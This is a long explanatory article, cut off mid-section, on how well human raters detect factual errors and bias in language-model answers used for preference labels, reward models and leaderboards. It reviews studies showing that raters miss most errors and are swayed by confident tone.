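# How well human raters detect factual errors and bias when they compare language-model answers

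## What do raters compare, and what are their choices used for?

Pairwise comparison is a way of judging language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A human rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the recorded choice is called a preference label. Companies train models on these labels through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) credits RLHF with much of ChatGPT's early success in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Public leaderboards also use this kind of choice to rank models.

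The approach depends on the idea that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Lambert counts this among the main reasons the approach works. The idea is plausible for tone and clarity but less obvious for facts, because some errors are noticeable only to someone who looks them up, and raters miss many of these.

### One comparison from start to finish

In an invented example, a user asks why the Suez Canal mattered to nineteenth-century trade. Answer A explains in four plain sentences that the canal, which opened in 1869, let ships sail from Europe to Asia without going around Africa. Answer B makes the same point at greater length, with headings and a paragraph on British policy, but it says the canal opened in 1867, which is the only error in either answer.

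The rater's next steps depend on the instructions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker Nvidia, publishes its rater guidelines in full, along with more than 40,000 comparisons. Raters first score each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness and completeness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. They also tick boxes for particular faults, such as "Contains incorrect information" and "Key information is missing". They may use a search engine to check facts but may not use a language model. Then they choose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declare neither answer valid, and give their reason in 10 to 50 words. There is no option for a tie, so a rater who sees no difference should lean slightly towards the shorter answer.

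A rater who looks up the canal will find the mistake and tick the box against Answer B, but that need not decide the comparison. Under the Nvidia guidelines, overall helpfulness comes first and correctness second, and raters are to weigh the effect of mistakes rather than count them. In the guidelines' example, a question asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. An answer that correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city should beat one that names England and gets the date and city right. In the Suez case, the date is incidental to a question about trade, so a careful rater could mark the error and still prefer Answer B. A rater who never checked would probably prefer Answer B too, and both would leave the same preference label.

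Other projects give raters different instructions. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) picked the answer they would rather receive, on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 16 raters who compared long reports with the model names hidden. They had to choose one report, with no ties allowed, and explain the choice in one to three sentences, but they received no fixed weights for the different qualities. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries were told to follow their own opinion instead of an outside standard. Under that last instruction, it is hard to call a vote for Answer B a mistake, since the rater has accurately reported a preference.

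To combine the individual choices into one label, Wang and colleagues collect three to five judgements per pair and discard the pair if any rater finds neither answer valid. Otherwise, they keep the three judgements that agree most, average them and round to a whole number. Suppose four people judge the Suez pair. Three skim it and favour Answer B, with scores of +2, +2 and +1. The fourth looks up the date and gives −2. The procedure keeps the first three scores, whose average of 1.67 rounds to 2, and discards the score from the only person who caught the error. The rule is meant to remove careless raters, and it may usually do so, but it can also remove a careful rater who disagrees with the rest.

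For training, developers commonly reduce the result further to a prompt with one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer. Lambert points out that "chosen" means better than the alternative on the screen rather than correct, and both answers may be wrong.

### Three uses for the labels

The labels' main use in training is to build a reward model, a model that scores answers as raters would. Developers need one because RLHF involves far more answers than people could read. The usual mathematics comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952; *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) traces its use with pairwise preferences in reward modelling to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. Each answer has a score, r, and the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a rater prefers one to the other:

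P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Two answers with equal scores each win 50% of the time. The gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the higher-scoring answer's odds of winning. An answer that wins 60% of the time has odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, which is a gap of about 0.41. A 90% win rate means odds of 9 and a gap of about 2.20. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change any win rate, so a score has no meaning on its own, and no value of r means that an answer is true.

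A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. During training, it scores both answers in a pair, and its penalty is −log of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If it scores the two equally, the penalty is 0.69. If it scores the chosen answer 2.20 higher, the penalty falls to 0.11, and if it scores the rejected answer 2.20 higher, the penalty rises to 2.30. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. For the Suez pair, this pushes Answer B's score above Answer A's, even though Answer B contains the false date. The developer then trains the language model itself to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

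Public leaderboards use the same formula to score whole models instead of single answers. The best known is Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names straight after the vote, and only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. Arena multiplies the Bradley-Terry scores by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them resemble chess ratings. This rescaling doesn't change the predictions. On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) held 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than the runner-up, which implies that it would win only about 50 or 51% of votes between the two.

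These votes also matter outside the leaderboard. Arena removes identifying details from conversations and shares them with companies that are improving their models, and LMArena wrote that users' preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. Arena also adjusts its rankings for style by adding style features to the formula. This can reduce the advantage Answer B gets from its headings, but it doesn't check the date.

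The third use is to test model judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of people. A model judge costs little to run, so developers want to know whether its choices match human ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 31,250 human judgements on answers to open-ended prompts through the online platform Prolific, some as ratings of one answer and some as pairwise choices, and compared them with ratings from models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models, relabelled a human-verified collection using different mixtures of human and machine work, and measured how often each set of new labels agreed with the original. Agreement with human labels is a sensible test for matters of taste, but on factual questions it can penalise the better judge. If the human label favours Answer B because nobody checked the date, a model judge that catches the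 date error and picks Answer A is marked wrong.

### Errors, bias and the raters' own mistakes

"Factual error" and "hallucination" here both mean a statement that an answer presents as fact but that is false or not supported by its source. A rater has to do different things to find different kinds of error. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of error | Example | What the rater must do |
|---|---|---|
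| Contradicts the source | The user pastes in a report that canal tolls rose by 5%, and the summary gives 15% | Read the answer against the report |
| Contradicts the world | The canal opened in 1867 | Know the date or look it up |
| Invented reference | The answer cites a history of the canal that nobody wrote | Search for the book and fail to find it |
| Misleading omission | The answer praises the shorter route to India but leaves out that sailing ships gained little from it | Know what is missing |

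Omissions fit the definition awkwardly, since every sentence in the answer may be true, but they belong with the other kinds because the reader still comes away believing something false. Search engines also help least with omissions, because the rater has no suspicious sentence to look up.

A biased answer has a political slant, repeats a stereotype, or treats groups unequally. An answer can be entirely accurate and still be biased, for example by giving one side of a tax dispute six sentences and the other side one. Developers often test for bias and factual errors separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers political even-handedness and stereotyping under one heading and factual hallucinations under another.

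Researchers also use "bias" for the habits of raters. For example, the biases in data collection that Lambert warns about include a preference for longer answers and for answers that open well. Those are systematic rater errors, meaning mistakes that raters repeatedly make in the same direction. Below, "bias" always means a property of the answer.

Some datasets cannot show how raters handle certain faults because raters never compare answers that contain them. Wang and colleagues removed answers containing bias and stereotypes before the comparisons began. Their guidelines also tell raters to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice and questions that need information from after July 2024. The remaining comparisons therefore provide little evidence of how well raters detect bias, or errors in the kinds of advice where mistakes could do the most harm.

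### Who the raters are

Crowdworkers come from online pools and have no training in the subject. Data companies supply contracted specialists, selecting them for a qualification. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions worked on Nvidia's dataset. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, science and coding questions, and Translated supplied those for other languages. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for coding questions, and fluency for multilingual questions.

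"Expert" has no fixed meaning across studies. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, it means someone with a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Two crowdworkers and two experts labeled each pair, so the two groups can be compared directly. After very long texts are removed, about 26% of the labels are ties, which *ResponseRank* excludes from both training and testing. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also uses a dataset with two crowdworkers and two experts per pair. These raters judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, before or alongside an overall preference, so readers of the data can see when a rater preferred the answer they rated less truthful.

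The third group is ordinary users, who vote on Arena or choose between two replies when an app such as ChatGPT offers them. They usually wrote the prompt and know what they wanted from it, but nobody has trained them or pays them to look anything up.

The leading laboratories keep most details of how they use these groups in 2026 private. Anthropic's system card, dated 1 September 2026, states that the company works with data work platforms whose workers carry out "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The passage doesn't include the number of workers or labels, or any instructions. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert writes that commercial buyers and vendors typically agree on detailed instructions, and the labels arrive in weekly batches. A small contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, with the early batches partly wasted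 while both sides work out what they want. Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human preference data along with the methods for collecting it.

Human choices are also no longer the only training signal. Where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correct answers directly. For other prompts, a language model may write a checklist, or rubric, and a model judge scores answers against it. Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI preferences in training the latest models is unknown. Human data is still used, and it is well suited to answers that no program can check, including much ordinary prose about the world.

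### How researchers score raters

Researchers score a rater against reference labels, which are the verdicts they take as correct. These labels usually come from experts or fact-checkers, who also make mistakes. Suppose a rater reads 100 answers, 20 of which contain an error according to the reference labels. The rater flags 15 answers, including 10 of those 20.

- **Recall** is the share of real errors that the rater flags: 10 of 20, or 50%.
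- **Precision** is the share of flags that are right: 10 of 15, or 67%.
- **False acceptance** means marking a wrong answer as correct. It happened with 10 of the 20 wrong answers. Some papers call this a false positive, though in error detection that term more often means flagging an answer that was fine.

Pairwise comparisons do not directly provide any of these measures, because a vote for Answer B does not show whether the rater noticed the false date. Many studies therefore show raters one answer at a time and ask whether it is correct. This change of format can alter the results. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had people assess the same eight texts by different methods. Comparing every pair took 61 minutes on average, while rating each text on its own took 26. GPT-4 ranked first under all four scoring methods,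 but the order of the models in the middle varied. With only five interviewees per method, the study is better evidence that format can affect results than of how large the effect is.

Where no reference label exists, researchers often report how far raters agree with one another. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people with similar habits will often match by luck. Chance-corrected agreement removes that part:

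(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two raters each pick the longer answer 70% of the time, regardless of content, they will agree on 58% of pairs by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they actually agree on 80%, their agreement corrected for chance is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 on a version of this measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, but they calculated it after removing outlying judgements and the most disputed pairs. Raters can also agree and be wrong, as when they all overlook the 1867 in Answer B.

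## How many factual errors do raters find?

In the study that most closely measured how many factual errors raters find in long answers, each rater flagged about one in five on average. Like most research on the question, the study showed raters one answer at a time, so it didn't test whether noticing an error would change which of two answers a rater prefers.

### How the medical study worked

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, built a dataset called MDHJudgments from 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. GPT-4.1 wrote 140 of the answers with instructions to insert a factual error. Two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, wrote the other 401, in which any errors were unprompted.

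Twenty people did the first pass: six AI researchers, six students training for medical professions and eight medical professionals. Each rater read a whole answer and scored its accuracy from 1 to 3, then went back through it and marked each section, roughly a paragraph long, that contained an error. The researchers and students had to find at least one source for each answer, while the medical professionals could rely on what they already knew. Most answers had at least two raters.

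GPT-5 then checked the same sections for errors that people might have missed. Its prompt described errors as fairly rare and required it to be very confident before reporting one.

In the last stage, adjudicators reviewed 834 sections. The first-pass raters had disagreed on 402 of these. GPT-5 alone had flagged another 389, and the raters alone had flagged 8. The remaining 35 came from answers with a planted error that everybody had missed. Cecil and Freedman hired two groups of adjudicators: 21 general practitioners, who answered from their own knowledge, and 156 fact-checkers, who had to look for evidence online. Both groups could read the comments that the raters and GPT-5 had left, without knowing which came from a person.

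A factual error can be confined to one small detail. In one case, a parent asked whether a teenager's cramps and greasy stools meant that a treatment had stopped working. The chatbot listed inflammatory bowel disease as a possible cause and said that Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis can lead to poor absorption and greasy stools. This is true of Crohn's disease, but ulcerative colitis usually does not have these effects, because it affects the colon and the body absorbs fat higher up in the gut. GPT-5 flagged the section. The medical adjudicator at first saw nothing wrong, but after reading the comment wrote "I was initially wrong" and called the mistake a major error.

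### What the raters caught

| Who looked for errors | Reference labels | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One first-pass rater | Medical experts | 21% | 87% |
| One first-pass rater | Fact-checkers | 20% | 75% |
| GPT-5, original run | Medical experts | 71% | 90% |
| GPT-5, original run | Fact-checkers | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-5, new runs | Medical experts | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-5, new runs | Fact-checkers | 74% | 81% |
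| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Medical experts | 59% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Fact-checkers | 65% | 81% |

For every 100 errors the medical experts confirmed, a first-pass rater flagged 21 and also flagged about three correct sections. A flag was therefore good evidence of an error, but an unflagged section could easily still be wrong.

GPT-5's original run had an advantage because its flags helped determine which sections the adjudicators saw. To check how much this mattered, Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash nine more times each and scored the new flags against the existing labels. The table gives the median of those runs. Recall fell but was still about three times a human rater's.

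All three groups of raters missed most of the errors. The medical professionals found 11–12% of them, the students 22–23% and the AI researchers 35–37%. The groups read different sections, so these differences are weak evidence about the value of medical training. However, the medical professionals' lower recall is consistent with the rules of the task, which allowed only them to skip looking things up.

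The missed errors also distorted the first assessment of GPT-5. If the researchers had skipped adjudication and kept only the sections on which all the raters agreed, just six sections would have had an error label. GPT-5 flagged five of those six, but its precision would have been 2%, because nearly everything else it flagged would have counted as a false alarm. With adjudicated labels, the same flags had a precision of 90%. Testing an error detector against incomplete human labels can therefore lead people to reject a good one.

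### Why the raters seemed to agree

The first-pass raters had a recall of 20%, but they gave the same verdict on a section about 85% of the time because they mostly agreed that sections were fine.

Cecil and Freedman counted every pair of raters who had judged the same section, 13,217 pairs in all. Both raters marked an error in 313 pairs, neither did in 10,859, and they disagreed in 2,045. Observed agreement is therefore

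(313 + 10,859) / 13,217 = 0.845

The next step is to work out how often they would have agreed by luck. Each pair contains two marks, which makes 26,434 marks. Of these, 2 × 313 + 2,045 = 2,671 said "error", or 10.1%. Two people who each marked 10.1% of sections at random would both say "error" about 1% of the time and both say "no error" about 81% of the time:

0.101² + 0.899² = 0.818

Chance-corrected agreement is then

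(0.845 − 0.818) / (1 − 0.818) = 0.15

This level of agreement is close to chance. In the same counts, when one rater in a pair marked an error, the other also marked one only 23% of the time. Someone who marked every section "no error" without reading it would have agreed with the raters 90% of the time, more often than the raters agreed with one another.

Accuracy has a similar weakness. If 20% of answers are wrong, a rater who never flags anything is 80% accurate. An accuracy figure, such as the 75.1% that Google DeepMind found for unassisted raters, therefore can't be compared directly with a recall of 20%.

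### How solid is the one-in-five figure?

The main limitation is that adjudicators saw only sections where something pointed to a possible error. They did not see more than half of the sections containing medical claims. If the raters and GPT-5 all missed a mistake in one of those sections, the section counted as correct. Such errors would make the raters' true recall lower than 20%.

Other features of the study, however, make raters look worse at finding errors than they were. The first-pass instructions told raters that they didn't need to verify references, but the medical adjudicators' instructions listed references to incorrect or non-existent publications as an example of a minor error. Roughly a fifth of the sections that adjudicators confirmed as errors had a comment about citations, so some of the errors counted as missed were ones that raters hadn't been asked to check for.

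The comments may also have swayed the adjudicators. The medical experts found errors in 65% of cases before reading the comments and in another 20% afterwards. For those later verdicts, they were instructed to assume that the comments were correct. A persuasive but mistaken comment could therefore have led them to count a sound section as an error that the raters had missed.

The adjudicators did not agree especially well with each other either. Two medical experts who reviewed the same section gave the same verdict 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers 67% of the time. The medical experts marked nearly all of these disputed sections as errors, so they would have agreed almost as often by chance, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.05. In one dispute, the chatbot had stated that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks, can leave teenagers with long-term fatigue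 and dizziness. The fact-checker found no support for the claim and treated it as a fabrication, while the medical expert saw no error.

For these reasons, one in five is a rough figure. There is stronger evidence that raters missed important errors. In 35% of their judgements, the medical experts found a major error before reading any comments, and at least one earlier rater or GPT-5 had passed each of those sections.

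### Missing errors in other datasets

Cecil and Freedman repeated the exercise on MedExpert, a dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy, maternal health and young adults' mental health. Its expert raters had read one answer at a time and marked the sentences with errors. GPT-5 checked the same material, and new medical experts reviewed 124 sections where its labels differed from the published ones.

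GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that the dataset treated as correct, and the adjudicators upheld 51 of those flags (78%). Some errors were trivial, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test that samples the fluid around a fetus. Others could cause harm, such as a claim about how much vaginal bleeding is normal after the procedure. The original raters had focused on clinical harm, so some of the new errors probably fell outside their task. The published labels were therefore incomplete, but we can't calculate the raters' recall because nobody knows how many errors the dataset contains.

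In the other 59 sections, the dataset recorded an error that GPT-5 had not flagged. The adjudicators upheld 32 of these errors, so people had caught real ones that the model missed, but some of the original error labels were doubtful.

Raters miss errors even when the source is in front of them. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, re-examined summaries that earlier raters had checked one at a time against the original texts. A language model proposed further errors, and the researchers reviewed each proposal. The number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, so the earlier labels had covered at most 76% of the errors. Of 500 summaries that the earlier raters had judged consistent with the source, 128 contained an error.

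That is far better than 20%, but the task was easier because everything a rater needed was on the page. The earlier raters also had less reason to be thorough. Their job was to explain what was wrong so that someone could fix the summary, which didn't require a complete list of errors.

### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can avoid some of the doubt about reference labels by planting the errors themselves. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, an early experiment of this kind, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general questions, one accurate, one with a minor hallucination and one with a major hallucination. For a question about the colour of the Sun seen from space, the accurate answer is white, the minor hallucination is pale violet, and the major one is neon green, with a story about space agencies keeping the colour secret.

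The 419 participants, recruited through Prolific, each rated 18 answers one at a time. Half saw a notice alongside every answer saying that the answer might contain inaccurate information.

| | Minor hallucinations recognised | Major hallucinations recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 25% | 48% |
| Warning | 32% | 57% |

The warning helped a little and did not make participants distrust accurate answers, which they still rated about 4 out of 5 on average. Even with the warning, they missed two-thirds of the minor hallucinations and more than 40% of the major ones, which included errors as obvious as calling the Sun green.

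GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but a newer experiment found similar results with answers written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each saw 18 responses, again one at a time, and rated their accuracy on a five-point scale. False answers scored only about 0.8 points below true ones, and the gap was smaller among people who dislike uncertainty and prefer definite answers. In the 2024 experiment, the gap without a warning was about 0.7 points for minor hallucinations and 1.4 for major ones. The newer false answers were therefore about as convincing as the older minor ones, though the experiments used different questions and participants, and an average rating can't be converted into recall.

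Neither experiment tested what people do when they can open the sources with one click. A pilot in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer. In it, 21 people each evaluated three answers, one at a time, with supporting sources available. The answers gave advice on everyday decisions, such as choosing a hotel or a car. One answer was correct, one contained a factual error that contradicted its source, and one reported its sources accurately but broke one of the user's stated requirements. For example, it might recommend a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed within one.

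Six of the 21 people identified the broken requirement, and one identified the factual error. Because so few people found factual errors, the researchers dropped them from the main study and planted only broken requirements. The 180 participants in that study named the problem in 38% of the faulty answers, and in 30% when the assistant had first asked about their preferences. They could find the fault without searching elsewhere, because the requirements stayed on screen next to an answer of about 200 words.

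These participants were playing the part of users, and their instructions never mentioned errors, so paid raters whose job is to find mistakes may do better. Some participants also noticed faults without writing them down. Afterwards, participants said they had spotted 50% of the faults when the task had no preference questions and 40% when it did. They still missed roughly half the faults, though the task only required comparing a short answer with a short list.

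### Why subtle errors get through

Raters do much better when they can check a statement directly. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people a series of pictures for six seconds each, and followed each picture with one sentence describing it. Half of the sentences contained an error. The participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly and recognised 86% to 91% of the errors, depending on the type of error. They had just seen the evidence and had only one sentence to check at a time.

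A rater who reads a long answer usually has none of these advantages. The error may be a few words in an otherwise correct section, as with ulcerative colitis, and the rater has to suspect it before looking it up. Zhu and colleagues also recorded brain activity and found that early responses were stronger for errors participants caught than for accurate words or errors they missed. The missed errors seem not to have attracted the extra attention that leads someone to check.

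The text of an answer may contain few signs that it is wrong. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited an Apple language model that runs on the user's device. It tested whether a program, not human raters, could pick out confident wrong answers from features that users can see. The program scored 0.55 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The audit covered only one small model, but it suggests that close reading alone can fail to catch errors. A confident tone can also lead crowdworkers to count fewer errors than there are.

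Looking things up takes effort, and people often don't do it. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study opened a source for fewer than half of the answers. Knowing the subject only partly makes up for this. Cecil and Freedman's medical adjudicators needed more research before they could judge 12% of the cases, and the fact-checkers needed it for 35%.

Invented references, for example, are hard to spot because a title can look plausible even when the work doesn't exist. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes ten experts who examined answers to scholarly questions. Before they received a list of error types, only one to three of them mentioned any given type of hallucination. They caught false citation details only by chance, as when one expert noticed mistakes in their own name. With the list, the experts reported many more hallucinations.

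Raters can also overlook errors when they judge an answer as a whole. In the medical study, answers with errors in a larger share of their sections tended to get lower overall accuracy scores, but the correlation was −0.39, so differences in that share account for only about 15% of the variation in scores.

Among answers with three or more sections, most of those given the highest possible score had an error in at least one section, and several had errors in more than half of their sections. For answers with one or two sections, the most common overall score was "accurate" even when every section contained an error.

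Pairwise comparisons usually ask for this kind of overall judgement, which is a reason to expect raters to miss errors there too. Seeing two answers could help if they contradict each other. A rater who reads that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 in one answer and 1867 in the other has an obvious reason to check the date. If only one answer gives a date, or both give the same wrong one, the rater gets no such clue and still has twice as much to read.

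## How much does accuracy count when a rater picks the better answer?

An invented case shows how a wrong answer can win even when raters care about accuracy. Two answers are alike except that one contains an error, and raters notice the error 20% of the time, which is close to the rate in the medical study. Everyone who notices it picks the correct answer. The other 80% choose at random, so half of them pick the correct answer too:

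0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.60

The correct answer wins 60% of comparisons. Now suppose the wrong answer has a more attractive style, which draws 70% of the raters who missed the error:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44

The correct answer now wins 44% of comparisons, although raters find the error as often as before. A reward model trained on these choices would score the wrong answer about 0.24 higher. When 20% of raters detect the error, the wrong answer wins most comparisons if more than 62.5% of the remaining raters choose it for its style.

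The calculation assumes that anyone who notices the error votes against the answer containing it. But a rater can spot the wrong date in the Suez answer and still prefer that answer for its detail. If a quarter of the raters who notice an error do this, the correct answer's share falls from 44% to 39%. That share depends on how much weight raters give to the errors they notice, and on how strongly tone, citations and length sway raters who notice none.

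### What an overall score picks up

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, carried out an influential early study of the weight raters give to errors. They recruited crowdworkers through Prolific and had separate groups judge the same 900 texts. One group checked for ten kinds of error:

- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- acting like a person or offering to do things a chatbot can't do
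- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresenting what the user's prompt said
- self-contradiction

The other group did not see this list. They scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, imagining that they had sent the prompt themselves. Both groups saw two texts side by side but judged each one separately, so the task was somewhere between rating a single answer and choosing the better of two. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets.

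The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowers the overall score. Refusals had the largest effect. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt also lowered the score, but by much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they were also the rarest, so the study provides little evidence about how raters react to harmful content, for example.

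Factual errors may have a small effect because raters missed them or because raters noticed them and gave them little weight, and the regression can't separate the two. It relied on errors that crowdworkers had flagged, and they missed many. A text with an unnoticed error counted as accurate, which made the accurate and inaccurate texts more alike and shrank the estimated effect. Refusals are much easier to spot, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.94, compared with 0.64 for factual errors.

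As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced one of the two texts with the same model's answer to a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly gave the misplaced answer a lower overall score more than 97% of the time. But they also flagged more factual errors in these answers, even though the researchers had told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first, and that it influences how they judge particular faults. If so, a rater who likes an answer may be less inclined to look for mistakes in it.

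Raters also seem to give errors more weight when they have just checked for them. The crowdworkers who checked for errors before giving an overall score gave scores that followed the errors more closely than those of the group that had never seen the list. Guidelines like Nvidia's, which make raters score correctness before they choose, may therefore make accuracy count for more than simply asking which answer is better.

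### Confident answers get away with more errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of the answers. They gave the models hidden instructions to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. Because these instructions might change how many errors the models made, the three researchers checked 300 answers themselves and used their own verdicts as reference labels. The table leaves out answers that refused the request.

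| Tone the model was asked for | Answers in which crowdworkers flagged a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers flagged the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Even if every flag was right, crowdworkers caught only about one in eleven wrong answers when the tone was assertive, compared with one in five when there was no instruction about tone and just over half when the tone was cautious. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they received £0.60 per pair and typically earned more than £13 an hour, which implies that they spent less than three minutes checking both answers for every kind of error.

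The researchers' own check has limits. They knew what they expected to find and could easily recognise an assertive answer, so their expectations could have influenced their verdicts. The sample was also small. If the 300 answers were divided equally among the five versions, the percentages in the last column represent roughly 6, 12 and 14 wrong answers, too few to show that an assertive tone makes models less accurate. The evidence that crowdworkers overlook errors in assertive answers is stronger, because the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide to be due to chance.

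Complex language had no such effect. Crowdworkers flagged factual errors in 5.1% of the simply worded answers and 4.4% of the complex ones.

Confident answers also earned higher scores. A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive each answer was, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. Hosking and colleagues point out that a confident tone may raise the score, or a good answer may sound more confident. Refusals may also have contributed to the correlation, because raters dislike them and the cautious instruction raised their rate from 3.5% to 24%. Quality and assertiveness do not have to go together, though, since answers from Command 52B sounded less assertive than those from Llama 2 at the same quality score. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, which developed Command.

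A confident tone makes a wrong answer's errors harder to notice, and it may also raise that answer's score. In the opening calculation, if raters notice the error about 9% of the time instead of 20%, and still pick the wrong answer 70% of the time when they miss it, the correct answer's share of wins falls from 44% to 36%.

Later work mostly supports these findings. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues analysed choices between answers from real conversations. They found that people were less sensitive to errors than language models were, and favoured answers that supported their own views. Surge AI disagreed with 52% of the 500 leaderboard votes it re-checked, but it doesn't explain how it judged them. The company sells human labelling, so it benefits from doubts about volunteer votes.

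*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) directly tested the effect of cautious wording. In the experiment, 210 people read a model's messages about its moves, one at a time, and judged whether each move followed an instruction to place a puzzle piece. Hedging lowered the model's apparent confidence from 85.5 to 58.5 out of 100, and the share of its correct moves that people accepted from 79.0% to 73.7%. But it also made people better at telling right moves from wrong ones. An exploratory version with a different rule for when to hedge did not bring the same improvement, so the benefit seems to depend on hedging in the right places.

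### A false answer or an admission of ignorance

When a model does not know something, it can admit this or guess. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) tested which reply people prefer. The 300 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, each chose their preferred ChatGPT answer in five pairs. The researchers concluded that users prefer falsehoods even when they can see what is false, but the design of the experiments supports a narrower conclusion.

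In two of the four experiments, both answers had the same text, including the same false statements, but one version bolded and underlined true statements and crossed out false ones in grey. In the simpler experiment, participants chose the unmarked version 60% of the time. In the other, participants had to judge afterwards whether one of the sentences was true, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. Their choices between the two versions split 51% to 49%.

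The unmarked version was no less accurate than the marked one, so neither result shows a preference for falsehood. Participants commented that the unmarked version looked neater. In the simpler experiment, they also had both versions on screen, so they could read the markings in one and still vote for the other because of how it looked.

The remaining two experiments used questions about events that ChatGPT had no information about. People chose between an answer stating this and one that confidently gave false information. The instructions explained the difference, yet people chose the false answer 70% of the time. When they also had to judge a sentence afterwards, they chose it 68% of the time.

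These choices show a preference for a known falsehood over an honest but unhelpful reply. Neither experiment offered an answer that was both correct and informative, so the results don't show that people prefer false answers to true ones. The participants' choices conflicted with their stated views. In the experiment where 68% of choices went to the false answer, participants rated the importance of providing only accurate information at 4.8 out of 5, and the importance of providing information even if it is incorrect at 1.25.

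The statistical tests treated each person's five choices as independent, which overstates the evidence if people tend to make the same choice each time. In the most extreme case, everyone makes the same choice all five times, so the sample size is the number of people. The 70% preference for false answers would then come from 71 people instead of 355 choices and still be very unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.001). The 60% preference for unmarked text would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p ≈ 0.08).

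Other evidence also suggests that raters dislike honest but unhelpful answers. Refusals lowered scores most in Hosking and colleagues' regression, and Li and colleagues found that people clearly disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits. An accurate reply is therefore at a particular disadvantage when it is "I don't know".

### Do citations help raters or impress them?

Citations should make accuracy count for more, because they show a rater where to check a claim. But they can also make an answer look reliable to a rater who doesn't check them.

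In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 303 people. Participants asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated their trust in each short answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the links came from other people's questions and were unrelated to the answer.

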